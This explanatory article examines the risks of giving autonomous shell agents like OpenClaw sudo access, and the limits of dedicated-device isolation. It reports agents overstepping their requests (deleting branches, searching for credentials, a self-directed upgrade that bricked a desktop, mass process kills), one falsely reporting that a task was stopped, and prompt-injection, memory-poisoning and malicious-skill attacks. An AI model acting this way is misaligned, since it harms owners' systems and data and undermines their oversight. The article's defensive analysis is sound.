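# Autonomous agents with sudo shell access: the risks, and why they belong on a dedicated, isolated device

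## What a shell agent is and why people give it its own machine

A shell agent is a program in which a language model chooses commands, runs them in a shell, reads the output and continues without a person choosing each step. A shell is a text interface for typing commands to an operating system, such as the one in the Mac's Terminal app. Shell commands can read and delete files, install software, stop services and log in to other computers, so an agent that can run any of them can do nearly everything its owner could do from the keyboard. An ordinary chatbot can also write a command that deletes a folder, but a person has to run it.

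Some shell agents are programming tools that a developer starts for a particular job. Others, of which OpenClaw is the best known, run all day and take requests by chat message. In the first months of 2026, many OpenClaw owners bought a separate computer for it. How much that computer protects them depends on the details of their accounts, passwords and home networks.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a developer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. Codex first assembles a prompt, the text it will send to the language model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, the current folder and, at the end, the developer's request. One of the tools runs shell commands.

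The model can only send back text, either a final answer or a request for a tool. Here it requests `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command on the developer's computer, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The model can now take the file into account and request another command, perhaps one that writes the diagram, and Codex runs that too. The loop stops when the model replies to the developer without requesting another tool.

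Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, though the developer may see only one request and one reply. Codex can pause to ask permission for a command, depending on its settings, but the loop itself doesn't require a person to approve anything.

Whatever a command prints also goes into the same prompt as the owner's request. If the agent opens a web page or an email, the model receives a stranger's words alongside its owner's. Prompt injection exploits this with text in a page, message or file that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex eventually replaces a long conversation with a condensed version, which the model works from late in a big job.

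OpenClaw runs the same cycle but allows it to continue for longer. The *Agent loop* page of its documentation lists a default limit of 48 hours for each model attempt. If the attempt fails and the owner has configured a fallback model, the fallback gets a fresh 48 hours. The owner can also remove the limit. The documentation also describes scheduled runs, which start without a new message. Most runs presumably finish in minutes, but the defaults allow an agent to keep issuing commands for two days, including while its owner sleeps.

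### Accounts, root and sudo

An operating system decides whether to allow a command partly based on which account issued it. An ordinary user account can change its own files but not the system's. Root, the administrator account on Linux and similar systems, is exempt from ordinary file and process permissions. The sudo tool lets an ordinary account run commands as root, with or without a password.

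Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, illustrates sudo in its announcement of a security update to its operating system. A regular user who tries to copy a file into the system folder `/usr/share` is refused, but the same command succeeds with `sudo` in front of it. With passwordless sudo, the user only has to add that word. This was the default on Raspberry Pi's system until version 6.2, released in April 2026 according to Linuxiac's *Raspberry Pi OS April Update Disables Passwordless sudo by Default*. New installations now require the user's password, then don't require it again for five minutes. Existing installations keep the old behaviour unless the owner changes it.

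A shell agent inherits all of this from whoever starts it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs such as OpenClaw run with the full privileges of the user who launches them. The paper contrasts them with software libraries for building agents, where the developer decides what the finished program may do. A local agent comes already connected to the shell, the files and the browser. It also has no internal privilege boundary, so a bug in the part that loads add-ons has the same privileges as the part that runs commands. Such bugs are not rare. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code for their tests. If the launching account has passwordless sudo, the agent can act as root whenever the model puts `sudo` in front of a command.

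An agent's reach is everything it can read or change with its permissions, credentials and network connections together, so it can extend beyond the computer the agent runs on. A credential is a password, key, token or logged-in session that proves identity to another system, and an agent that can read a file containing one can usually use it to access that system. The local network is the devices behind the same home or office router, which can often contact one another without going through the internet. A programmer's agent may also be able to reach a production system, a live system that customers or an organisation depend on, such as a shop's order database, as opposed to a test or staging copy.

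Advice on agents also often mentions containers and virtual machines, which separate software on a single computer. A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. A virtual machine behaves like a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so software inside it has to get through one more layer to reach the host. A dedicated device provides more separation because it is a physical computer used only for the agent, and it holds nothing its owner can't risk losing. An everyday computer is the one a person uses for work, banking and email, and on which they stay logged in to their accounts.

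### OpenClaw and the spare computer

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, who first called it WhatsApp Relay. He soon renamed it Clawd, or Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic objected to the name. Steinberger's announcement of the final name describes a polite request from the company's legal team, while Drew's *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters* describes legal threats. Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw three days later. By then the project had drawn two million visitors in a single week and had more than 100,000 stars, which users give to projects they like on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation took over the software, which reached version 2.0 at the end of August.

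People talked to it through messaging apps, which set it apart from the coding agents. An owner sends a message on WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, and the agent does the work on a laptop, home server or rented server that the owner has chosen. To answer messages at any hour, the agent needs a computer that stays on, and a laptop carried in a bag is usually asleep. So part of the appeal of a second machine was convenience, even without considering safety.

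Safety was the other reason. Twingate's *Deploying OpenClaw (Formerly ClawdBot) Without Exposing Your Infrastructure* describes a rush to buy Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, in the last week of January. It attributes the rush to people not wanting experimental software near what a developer's work machine holds, which includes login keys for other computers, cloud and GitHub credentials, access to production databases and a browser with many logged-in sessions. Twingate goes on to recommend its own remote-access software, but its list of what a developer's computer holds is hard to dispute.

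Apple's sales partly support the story, though less than the headlines suggest. On an earnings call on 30 April, chief executive Tim Cook said customers had taken to the Mac mini and the larger Mac Studio for AI and agentic tools faster than Apple had predicted. Fortune (2026) reported that Apple had dropped the $599 Mac mini after it sold out at most outlets. 9to5Mac's *Apple says supply constraints for Mac mini and Mac Studio to persist* (2026) names OpenClaw as an example of what Cook meant. But Cook blamed the shortage mainly on limited capacity for making advanced chips. Some buyers also wanted a fast machine to run language models themselves, and the sales figures don't distinguish them from buyers who wanted to keep an agent away from their files.

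The Raspberry Pi, a complete computer on a circuit board about the size of a credit card, attracted a similar rush at a much lower price. Semafor's *AI agents drive buzz for Raspberry Pi mini-computers* (2026) reported in February that people were seeking the boards as a safer place to run OpenClaw than their main device. The company's shares rose by as much as 42% on 17 February, but that is poor evidence of how many people put an agent on a Pi. Danilo Masoni, who covered the rise for Reuters, mentions social-media talk about agents but also a share purchase by the chief executive, and two London traders told him the cause was unclear.

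A computer this small can do the job because the language model usually runs elsewhere. The board runs the loop, sending prompts to a provider such as OpenAI over the internet and carrying out the commands that come back. Unless the owner runs a model locally, the device can't be fully isolated, because it needs an internet connection and a credential for the model provider from the first day.

### What Raspberry Pi advises

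Raspberry Pi has made its own case for running an agent on a separate device. In an article on turning one of its boards into an AI agent, it warns that installing OpenClaw on a main computer gives the software deep access to the system and potentially to personal data, whereas a separate board provides "isolation, control, and peace of mind". A second article, which introduces OpenClaw to readers of Raspberry Pi's magazine, is blunter about the risks. It names prompt injection and warns that poorly vetted tasks can cause damage. It also describes a computer science student who asked his agent to join some online platforms. Without his knowledge, the agent set up a dating profile for him and began screening matches. The article advises keeping OpenClaw off the computer where it can get at the owner's mail, reminders and browser passwords.

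The company sells the boards, so it has a financial interest in recommending them, but the core of its advice is sound. An agent on a fresh Pi cannot delete the family photos on a laptop or read the passwords saved in its browser, unless someone has given the agent access to the laptop.

The February rush came about two months before Raspberry Pi switched off passwordless sudo, and the change does not affect existing installations. An owner who set up a board with the standard Raspberry Pi system in February, and has not changed the setting since, probably has an agent that can become root without a password. Such an agent controls the whole device, including any protective settings stored there. That is hard to reconcile with the talk of a secure environment, though it may be tolerable on a board with nothing else on it.

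### A separate computer, separate credentials, a separate network

"Run it on its own box" can mean three different protections, and people who say it often have only the hardware in mind.

A separate computer keeps the agent away from the files, programs and open sessions on the owner's other machines. If the agent wipes its disk, the owner loses only what was on that disk.

Separate credentials limit what the agent can do in other systems. An agent with its own email address and a low spending limit can do less harm than one logged in to its owner's mailbox and bank account. Changing the computer doesn't change this, because a command that deletes a message from an online mailbox has the same effect from any machine.

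Putting the device in its own network segment limits which other devices the agent can contact, because traffic to other parts of the network must pass through a firewall. A common way to create a segment is a VLAN, which divides one physical network into several logical ones. Outbound rules can also limit which outside addresses the device may contact.

NVIDIA's setup guide *Install a local-first AI agent* touches on all three in its opening caution. It strongly recommends an isolated system or virtual machine, dedicated accounts instead of the owner's main ones, and a control dashboard that is never open to the public internet without authentication. The dashboard advice is about keeping strangers out, but a separate network also has to restrict which other devices the agent can reach, such as the printer, the family laptop and the network storage drive.

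On its own, a dedicated device provides only a separate computer. Once a new Mac mini joins the home Wi-Fi, it can try to contact anything else on that network. Twingate is therefore wrong to say that the Mac mini approach creates a boundary between OpenClaw and everything else on the owner's network. It is also wrong to describe the approach as a way to "air-gap" an agent, because an air-gapped machine has no connection to other networks.

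Raspberry Pi's own examples show how quickly the protections can be lost. The first article describes making a wedding photo booth by installing OpenClaw on one Pi, giving it the login credentials for a second Pi and telling it to connect over SSH, the standard tool for running commands on another computer. The agent then built the booth's web page and set up its Wi-Fi hotspot and administrator access. This was harmless because the second Pi was also freshly installed, but a single message had extended the agent's access from one computer to two. The magazine article suggests tasks such as switching the lights on at sunset and scanning the owner's network every ten minutes for unknown devices, and neither would work from a network segment that was properly closed off. A reader commenting under the photo-booth article asked whether an agent on a separate board was not still a risk to the home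 network its owner uses for banking.

A spare computer doesn't reduce what the agent can do, but the two missing protections do. An assistant without access to the real mailbox cannot answer the real mail, and one that cannot contact the lights cannot switch them off. Every useful task is therefore a reason to restore some of the access that the owner bought the device to remove.

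## How an agent comes to run a harmful command

A harmful command goes through the same loop as a useful one but differs in what led the model to request it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of times when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, did something its user hadn't wanted. Anthropic sorts the possible causes into honest mistakes, overeager behaviour, prompt injection and misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal of its own. It had not seen such misalignment in practice when it published the post. Owners of agents like OpenClaw also have to worry about skills, third-party add-ons that give an agent new instructions or code.

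### A mistaken belief about the system

A model's only information about a particular computer is the text in its prompt, and it may fill gaps with guesses. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its log, a user on a shared computing cluster said "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. Checking the owner would probably have taken one more command, but nothing in the loop forces an agent to test a guess before acting on it.

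An agent can also mistake a shared database for a test copy. PocketOS, a software company, lost a production database after a similar guess. The command looks ordinary in these cases because deleting a job or a test database is routine work, but the agent runs it on a mistaken belief.

### A task pursued past what was asked

An agent can also have its facts right and still do more than its user would have allowed. Another of Anthropic's users asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A different agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to his desktop computer, and it went on to upgrade the computer, which left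 it unable to start.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026) traces one such run through its logs. The user reported a suspicious address crawling the system and told OpenClaw to eliminate the risk completely, without asking for confirmation. The agent listed the machine's network connections and flagged two outside addresses. It also found that authentication was switched off on OpenClaw's gateway, the process that connects the agent to the user's messages. It tried to block the addresses, but the firewall tool wasn't installed. It then tried to correct the gateway's settings, but the file was outside the folder it could write to. Finally, it tried to restart the gateway, couldn't find the service, killed the running process and tried to start it again by hand. The gateway stayed down, and the user's control page stopped working before the agent had finished its reply.

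Deng and colleagues call these changes unauthorised. That slightly understates the responsibility of the user, who had asked for drastic action and waived confirmation. But the user probably did not expect the gateway to stop working, and no command was obviously unreasonable given the one before it.

An agent with more permissions can do more damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check blocked the commands.

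### Prompt injection

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection by leaving text where the agent will read it, without having access to the agent itself. Deng and colleagues made a web page that looked like a security notice and contained an instruction to print "Hello World!" When OpenClaw retrieved the page, it printed the phrase and dropped the user's task. The phrase is harmless, but an attacker may be able to use the same method to make an agent run a harmful command.

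An injection can also affect the agent in later sessions. In another test, Deng and colleagues used one to add a rule to OpenClaw's long-term memory file to refuse any request that mentioned C++. In a later session, with no attacker involved, OpenClaw refused to write a simple C++ program. According to OpenClaw's documentation, restricting who can message the agent is not enough to prevent injection, because search results, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all contain instructions.

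The success rate of injection attacks depends heavily on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode, which checks each action automatically. With permission checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

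Anthropic paid for that comparison, and Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older Claude model. Someone targeting a particular owner could keep adjusting an attack until it worked. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences when attackers adapt, and adds that smaller or older models remain much easier to steer. A near-zero success rate against fixed attacks is therefore reassuring mainly about untargeted attacks.

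### A malicious skill

Installing a skill is close to running a stranger's software. Microsoft describes a plausible scenario in which an attacker could use a malicious skill to gain lasting control of an agent. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of more than 300 malicious skills on repositories such as ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry.

In this scenario, the attacker first publishes the skill on ClawHub, perhaps disguised as a utility, and promotes it in community channels. A developer, or the agent itself, then decides that the skill suits a task and installs it. Under permissive settings, the agent can install it without asking anyone.

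The attacker then wants access to the agent's state, which includes saved tokens, configuration and transcripts, and the task files and schedules that influence later runs. With a valid token, the attacker can reuse the agent's privileges in other systems through their normal interfaces. An email sent this way looks like it came from the owner's automation, so it may not raise an alarm.

The last step is persistence, which the attacker can achieve by changing settings, without leaving conventional malware behind. Microsoft's examples include a new scheduled task, a permanently approved tool and a new OAuth consent, which is a person's permission for one app to access their account on another service. Deleting the skill doesn't undo these changes. An OAuth consent can survive even a complete wipe of the computer, because the online service stores it.

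Microsoft also describes a variant that requires no installation. On Moltbook, a platform where agents post and read, an attacker can put instructions in a post and wait for agents that check the feed on a schedule to read it. One post can reach many agents, though Microsoft expects that in practice it will endanger those with high authority and weak controls.

Deng and colleagues showed that an attacker can steer an agent through a skill's description. They induced OpenClaw to create a fake weather skill, with a description written to give it priority over the real one. When asked an ordinary question about the weather, OpenClaw then used the fake skill and returned the attacker's output.

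### Why written instructions do not bind the model

An owner can reduce the chance that the model requests a harmful command by giving it rules, such as never deleting anything without asking and never obeying instructions in an email. But the rules are text in the same prompt as the emails, and the program that runs the commands doesn't check them against the rules. If the model requests a deletion anyway, the program carries it out. The agent may also lose a rule given in conversation when it condenses a long session.

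OpenClaw describes guardrails in the system prompt as "soft guidance only". For hard enforcement, it relies on limits on the tools an agent may use, approvals, lists of permitted senders, and sandboxing, which confines commands to a restricted environment. In the failed gateway repair, for example, the agent tried to change the settings file but couldn't because the file was out of bounds. Neither better reasoning nor a more persuasive injection would have enabled it to make the change.

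Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to check the agent's proposed actions. This classifier receives the user's messages and the actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. In Anthropic's first published test, it still let through 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The sample was small, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier, but consent is hard for people or models to judge from a vague request.

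Simple lists of forbidden commands have a different weakness. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, an agent's software can inspect a command before starting it but cannot control what the resulting process does. A list that blocks the delete command but allows Python achieves little, because a Python script can delete files too. Deng and colleagues exploited a similar gap by having OpenClaw assemble a disguised script through a series of innocuous file edits. When they asked the agent to run it, the script drove the processor to full load and the gateway disconnected. NVIDIA therefore recommends restrictions that the operating system enforces on every process, however it started.

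### Why approval prompts weaken with use

Asking a person to approve each command would catch many of these failures if the person read each one carefully. But NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that tests AI systems by attacking them, warns that frequent requests lead developers to approve risky actions out of habit, without reviewing them.

Anthropic's usage figures are consistent with that. Its earlier post reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most of those commands were presumably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

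In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer.

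Anthropic published these numbers while making auto mode the default for many of its customers, so it had an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers. The testers also worked in a purpose-built environment with none of their own files at risk. A developer connected to a live database would probably be more careful, so the exact percentage may not apply in other settings. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

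Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, so they effectively approve almost anything.

NVIDIA opposes remembered approvals as well. If a developer once lets an agent edit `~/.zshrc`, a file whose commands run whenever a terminal opens, an attacker could later use that approval to plant code there. Asking every time prevents this, but the extra prompts make people more habituated to approving them. NVIDIA's solution is to make prompts rare by letting the agent work freely inside one folder, having the operating system block the most sensitive files outright, and asking a person only about the unusual cases that remain.

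### What OpenClaw permits by default

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host without approval prompts when one trusted person operates the agent. The settings are `ask="off"` and `security="full"`, where "full" refers to permission to run commands rather than protection. OpenClaw calls this an intentional choice about user experience and says it is not a vulnerability by itself. Sandboxing is also off unless the owner enables it.

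According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the software ships with "conservative defaults". These mostly limit who can contact the agent. On a regular installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. These defaults keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but they do much less to stop it from following instructions that a stranger has put in a web page the owner asks it to summarise.

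Under OpenClaw's trust model, owners decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then think about the model. OpenClaw tells them to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to design the system so that manipulation does limited damage. It normally closes reports that demonstrate only a prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. This is consistent with its assumption, because if anyone who controls the text may control the model, another example isn't a new flaw.

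The position leaves the owner responsible for limiting damage, and the default settings don't limit it. Turning approvals on helps, but OpenClaw describes them as guardrails and recommends sandboxing and host isolation for strong boundaries. An agent with an unrestricted shell could presumably also edit the settings file in its owner's home folder, even though OpenClaw's configuration tool blocks it from changing the approval settings.

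### Flaws in the software around the model

An agent can also run a harmful command because of a flaw in its runtime, the software between the model and the computer. Zhang and colleagues looked for such flaws in ClawAudit, their audit of the code that builds prompts, interprets the model's replies, runs tools, loads skills, writes memories, makes network requests and checks permissions. If the code that interprets replies discards the model's refusal of a dangerous request, the refusal gives no protection. In one disclosed flaw, OpenClaw copied the name of a working folder into the system prompt without cleaning it, so a maliciously named folder could introduce instructions.

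OpenClaw published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. Researchers analysed 446 of them, excluding 130 because they couldn't recover the code change that fixed the flaw and 26 because the affected files contained no code their tools could scan. Of the 446, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, involved getting around an authorisation check. Another 31 allowed access to files outside the intended folder, and 30 allowed someone to inject shell commands.

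Standard code scanners missed most of these. Of 217 advisories set aside for testing, Semgrep detected 21.7% and CodeQL detected 13.8%. Adding rules written for agent runtimes raised those figures to 66.8% for Semgrep and 75.1% for CodeQL. The test was lenient because it counted any warning in a file changed by the fix as a detection. On OpenClaw's live code, the new rules produced thousands of warnings. A reviewer checked 50 of them and judged six (12%) correct.

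The advisory counts suggest that an owner shouldn't rely on the runtime's own permission checks as the final safeguard. They don't show that OpenClaw is worse than its rivals, which the audit didn't test. Advisories cover flaws that someone has found and disclosed, and a popular project attracts more people looking for them.

### A small chance, repeated

Even a very reliable agent runs a lot of commands. Suppose each command has a chance $p$ of being destructive, and that the commands are independent of one another. The chance that a single command is safe is $1-p$, the chance that all $n$ are safe is $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one destructive command is

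$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For example, if $p = 0.0001$ and an agent runs 6,000 commands in a month, about 200 a day, the chance of at least one destructive command that month is about 45%. If $p$ were ten times smaller, the chance would be about 6%.

These values of $p$ are invented, and no good measurement seems to exist. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, so neither figure gives the risk for an ordinary session or a single command.

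In the same illustration, a person who stopped 13.6% of the destructive commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would lower the monthly chance from 45% to about 40%. A filter that stopped 89% would lower it to about 6%. These rough estimates assume that the study's dangerous commands resemble the ones an agent would produce in practice, which they may not.

Independence is the weakest assumption. Risk varies by command, from almost none for listing a folder to a good deal for clearing out old files. Failures also cluster, because one mistaken belief can lead to a run of bad commands and a malicious skill can corrupt everything that follows it. If destructive commands always came in bursts of ten, with the same average $p$, the chance of a bad month would drop to about 6%, but a bad month would bring ten destructive commands. When someone is attacking the agent, $p$ depends on the attacker's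 ability and persistence, so an uneventful month is weak evidence about the next one.

Better models, careful instructions and good filters can reduce $p$. Moving the agent to a separate computer doesn't reduce $p$, because the model reads the same emails and makes the same guesses there. It might raise $p$ if the owner feels safe enough to turn off the remaining checks. Isolation reduces the loss when a destructive command runs, which is why Microsoft tells anyone testing OpenClaw to treat the machine as disposable and to plan on rebuilding it.

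## What sudo adds and how the device can be damaged

The damage a destructive command can do depends on the permissions of the account that runs it, as well as on how isolated the device is. An agent on an ordinary account can ruin whatever that account owns. With sudo, it can also ruin or reconfigure the operating system. Sudo adds little to the owner's potential loss on a computer full of personal files, because the agent could already destroy those files without it, but it accounts for most of the harm the agent can do on an empty device.

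### What each account can change

Linux attaches an owner and a set of permissions to every file, and the kernel checks them against the account a program runs under, whether a person typed the command or a model chose it. On a typical Linux installation, the two accounts compare like this:

| | Ordinary account | Root |
|---|---|---|
| The user's files | Can read, change and delete all of them | The same |
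| Other accounts | Can read only what their permissions leave open; can't change their files or stop their programs | Can read, change or delete everything; can reset passwords and remove accounts |
| System packages | Can run them and install extra programs in its own folder | Can install, upgrade or remove any of them, including ones the system needs |
| Boot settings | Can't change them, but can start programs at its own login | Can replace the kernel, edit the bootloader and add services that start with the computer |
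| Firewall | Can't change the rules, but can make any connection they allow | Can change or delete the rules on the device |
| Logs | Can change or delete its own programs' logs | Can also edit or delete the system's logs |
| Attached hardware | Can use devices it has permission for, such as a camera or a USB drive | Can erase any attached disk, load drivers and, on some hardware, replace firmware |

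On a Mac, Apple's System Integrity Protection stops even root from changing core system files, but root can still delete every user's documents.

If sudo requires a password, the left-hand column still applies to the agent until someone supplies it. *Shell Tool* describes how this works in an agent made by Docker, the company best known for its container software. By default, a sudo command that needs a password hangs until it times out, normally after 30 seconds. The agent then usually gives up and prints instructions for the owner to follow by hand. This is clumsy, but it lets the owner read a root command before running it.

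The owner can instead turn on a password prompt, which appears for each shell command that uses sudo. Entering the password once usually authorizes every use of sudo within that command, so a long command can do several things as root.

### One mistaken deletion under each account

Suppose an agent has to empty a project's build folder, whose path is stored in a variable called `FOLDER`. It runs `rm -rf "$FOLDER"/*`, which deletes everything inside the folder, subfolders included, without asking for confirmation. If an earlier step failed and left the variable empty, the target becomes `/*`, which means everything at the top of the file system. The Linux version of `rm` normally refuses to delete `/` itself, but the shell has already replaced `/*` with a list of the folders inside it, so that safeguard doesn't apply.

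On an ordinary account, the command works through that list in alphabetical order. It can't delete the folders that hold programs, the kernel and the system settings, so it prints "Permission denied" errors for them. In `/home`, it can't delete other people's files, but it empties its own user's folder, including the documents, the photos and the project it was meant to tidy. In `/media`, where plugged-in drives usually appear, it deletes any files the account can write to, which may include the backup. The computer still works afterwards, and the owner can log in, but the home folder is empty.

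With `sudo` in front, the command has permission to delete programs, the files the computer needs to start and the system settings. It deletes these first, then empties every user's home folder. `rm` can finish because it is already in memory, but most new commands soon fail, so neither the agent nor the owner can do much to repair the system from inside. The computer won't start again until someone reinstalls the operating system.

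Both runs destroy the same photos, but the one with sudo also destroys the system, the other accounts and the contents of any attached drive that the ordinary account couldn't write to.

Permission errors stop a command run as an ordinary user only if the agent does not try to get around them. The errors go back into the prompt, and if the model still misidentifies the target as a build folder, it may repeat the command with `sudo`, a common fix for permission errors. With passwordless sudo, the operating system does not prevent this.

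Docker's agent tries to catch such commands by their text. It labels recursive deletion and disk formatting as destructive, gives each a low, medium or high "blast radius", and then decides whether to ask the user. In its autonomous mode, it runs every command without asking. When it does ask, the user could easily approve this command, because its text is the same whether the variable is set or empty.

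### Permissions that amount to root

An account can still have root-level access after losing the right to use sudo. In its instructions for Linux, Docker warns that membership of the `docker` group "grants root-level privileges to the user". Docker's background service runs as root and starts containers for anyone in the group. A member can start a container with access to the host's entire disk and then change files there as root.

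Developers often join the `docker` group so that they don't have to type `sudo` before every Docker command. Permanent membership gives the same access to every process in their login session, including any agent they start. An owner who checks only the sudo settings would miss this access.

Docker also describes a setup in which the user enters a group password to open a shell with Docker access, but warns that this is not a security boundary against malicious code running as the same user. Such code can alter the user's shell settings or scripts and gain access through them once the user enters the password.

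The same reasoning applies to a sudo password if the agent runs under its owner's account. The agent doesn't need to know the password if it can tamper with something the owner will later run as root. An agent is unlikely to do this by mistake, so the password is decent protection against accidents, but it is much weaker against a malicious skill. Giving the agent a separate account, which the owner never uses for administration, removes most of this problem. For Docker, the company recommends either a "rootless" mode, in which the service runs without root, or a virtual machine.

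Narrower permissions can also give an account more power than they appear to. An administrator can configure sudo to allow only certain commands, but if one of them is a text editor, the account can change almost any file on the system. Write access to a script that root runs every night has much the same effect.

### Why the agent's own checks don't replace the account

Agent programs have their own restrictions, such as a setting that keeps file changes inside one folder. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these restrictions with an operating system's protections. The title refers to the most powerful of a processor's numbered privilege levels, ring 0, where the kernel runs. Li and colleagues use it partly as a metaphor, meaning that whatever the model outputs runs with the host user's full authority, with no lower privilege level for text that came from a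 stranger. They don't mean that agents run as root by default, and an agent on an ordinary account still gets permission errors from the kernel.

They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks, covering 19 areas such as files, processes and networking, and looked for a counterpart to each in agents. Their evidence came from product documentation, source code, research papers and their own experiments. They judged that only 11 mechanisms work in essentially the same way. Another 26 are "degraded", meaning the function exists but its protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that can be bypassed by another route. A further 14 exist in a changed form, including the audit log, which the agent can rewrite. They found no counterpart for the remaining 65 (56%), which include nine of the 12 file mechanisms, four of the eight for identity and privilege,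 and all six for limiting resource use.

It is easy to read too much into the 56%. Li and colleagues assigned 84 of the verdicts by analysis alone, without a test or a published example. The count also weights a missing debugger the same as missing privilege separation. The operating system under the agent still has its own protections, so an owner can set a memory limit in Linux even if the agent has none. The analysis held up fairly well when they tested 25 mechanisms. Only two verdicts changed, both from missing to degraded.

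The experiments by Li and colleagues matter more for an owner deciding about sudo. They ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in containers, without a person present. In one test, a script, in place of a model, issued commands to write a file outside the project folder. In the mode that bypasses approval prompts, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked the write, but a shell command wrote to the same place under all three programs.

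They then ran Gemini CLI with a real model. In all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had rejected the write. Five runs with one model are too few to give a reliable rate, but the scripted test shows that the shell route is open whichever tool a model tends to use. In their more cautious modes, Codex CLI runs commands in a kernel-enforced sandbox, and Claude Code asks for approval.

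A check built into one tool does not restrict what the agent does through the shell. The kernel's permission check covers every process, which is the kind of restriction NVIDIA recommends. An owner who grants sudo but relies on the agent to stay in its folder gives up the kernel's check, the more dependable of the two.

### Damage that a restart repairs

The mildest damage affects running programs but not the disk. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Many of the model's file searches were stuck, and every shell command it tried hung. It then issued `kill -9 -1`, which orders the immediate end of every process the model has permission to stop, but the command timed out and never executed.

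This happened while OpenAI was testing new safeguards. It had replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved, to see whether a new monitor would catch the misbehavior. The monitor missed this attempt, which OpenAI judged to be low-severity.

Schmalbach explains in *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* that how much the command would stop depends on the account that runs it. It stops every process the account has permission to stop, except the first process on the system and the one that sent the command, and gives them no chance to save their work. If a well-isolated agent has its own account, that may be very little. If the agent shares an account with its owner, it would include the owner's open programs. Root could stop nearly every program on the machine, including services that belong to other people.

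OpenAI's low rating seems fair for a command that never ran. If such a command did run, a restart would usually restore everything, though a database interrupted during a write might have damaged records.

A restart also ends runaway jobs, unless the agent has scheduled them to start again. Agents may not be able to stop these jobs themselves. None of the three programs that Li and colleagues tested exposed a memory limit, and when they had Claude Code stop a background task, it reported success while the process kept running.

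### The upgrade that stopped a desktop from starting

Damage to the operating system requires a repair or a reinstall. The best-known example is Buck Shlegeris's failed desktop upgrade in 2024. Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI risk research nonprofit Redwood Research, had written an agent in a few hundred lines of Python that connected Anthropic's Claude to his laptop's shell.

Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* quotes his post about the incident. He wanted to reach his desktop but didn't know its address, so he asked the agent whether it could connect, under the username `buck`, to the computer on his network that accepted SSH connections. Neowin's summary says he asked for software updates, but the request he quotes in the post doesn't mention any.

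Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* excerpts an account from The Register. The agent's first attempt to connect failed. It then searched the network with `nmap`, a tool that finds and examines devices, tried some simpler commands and eventually got through. An SSH key let it in without a password, and the `buck` account was allowed to use sudo on the desktop. Shlegeris told The Register he had expected the agent to find the computer and then stop.

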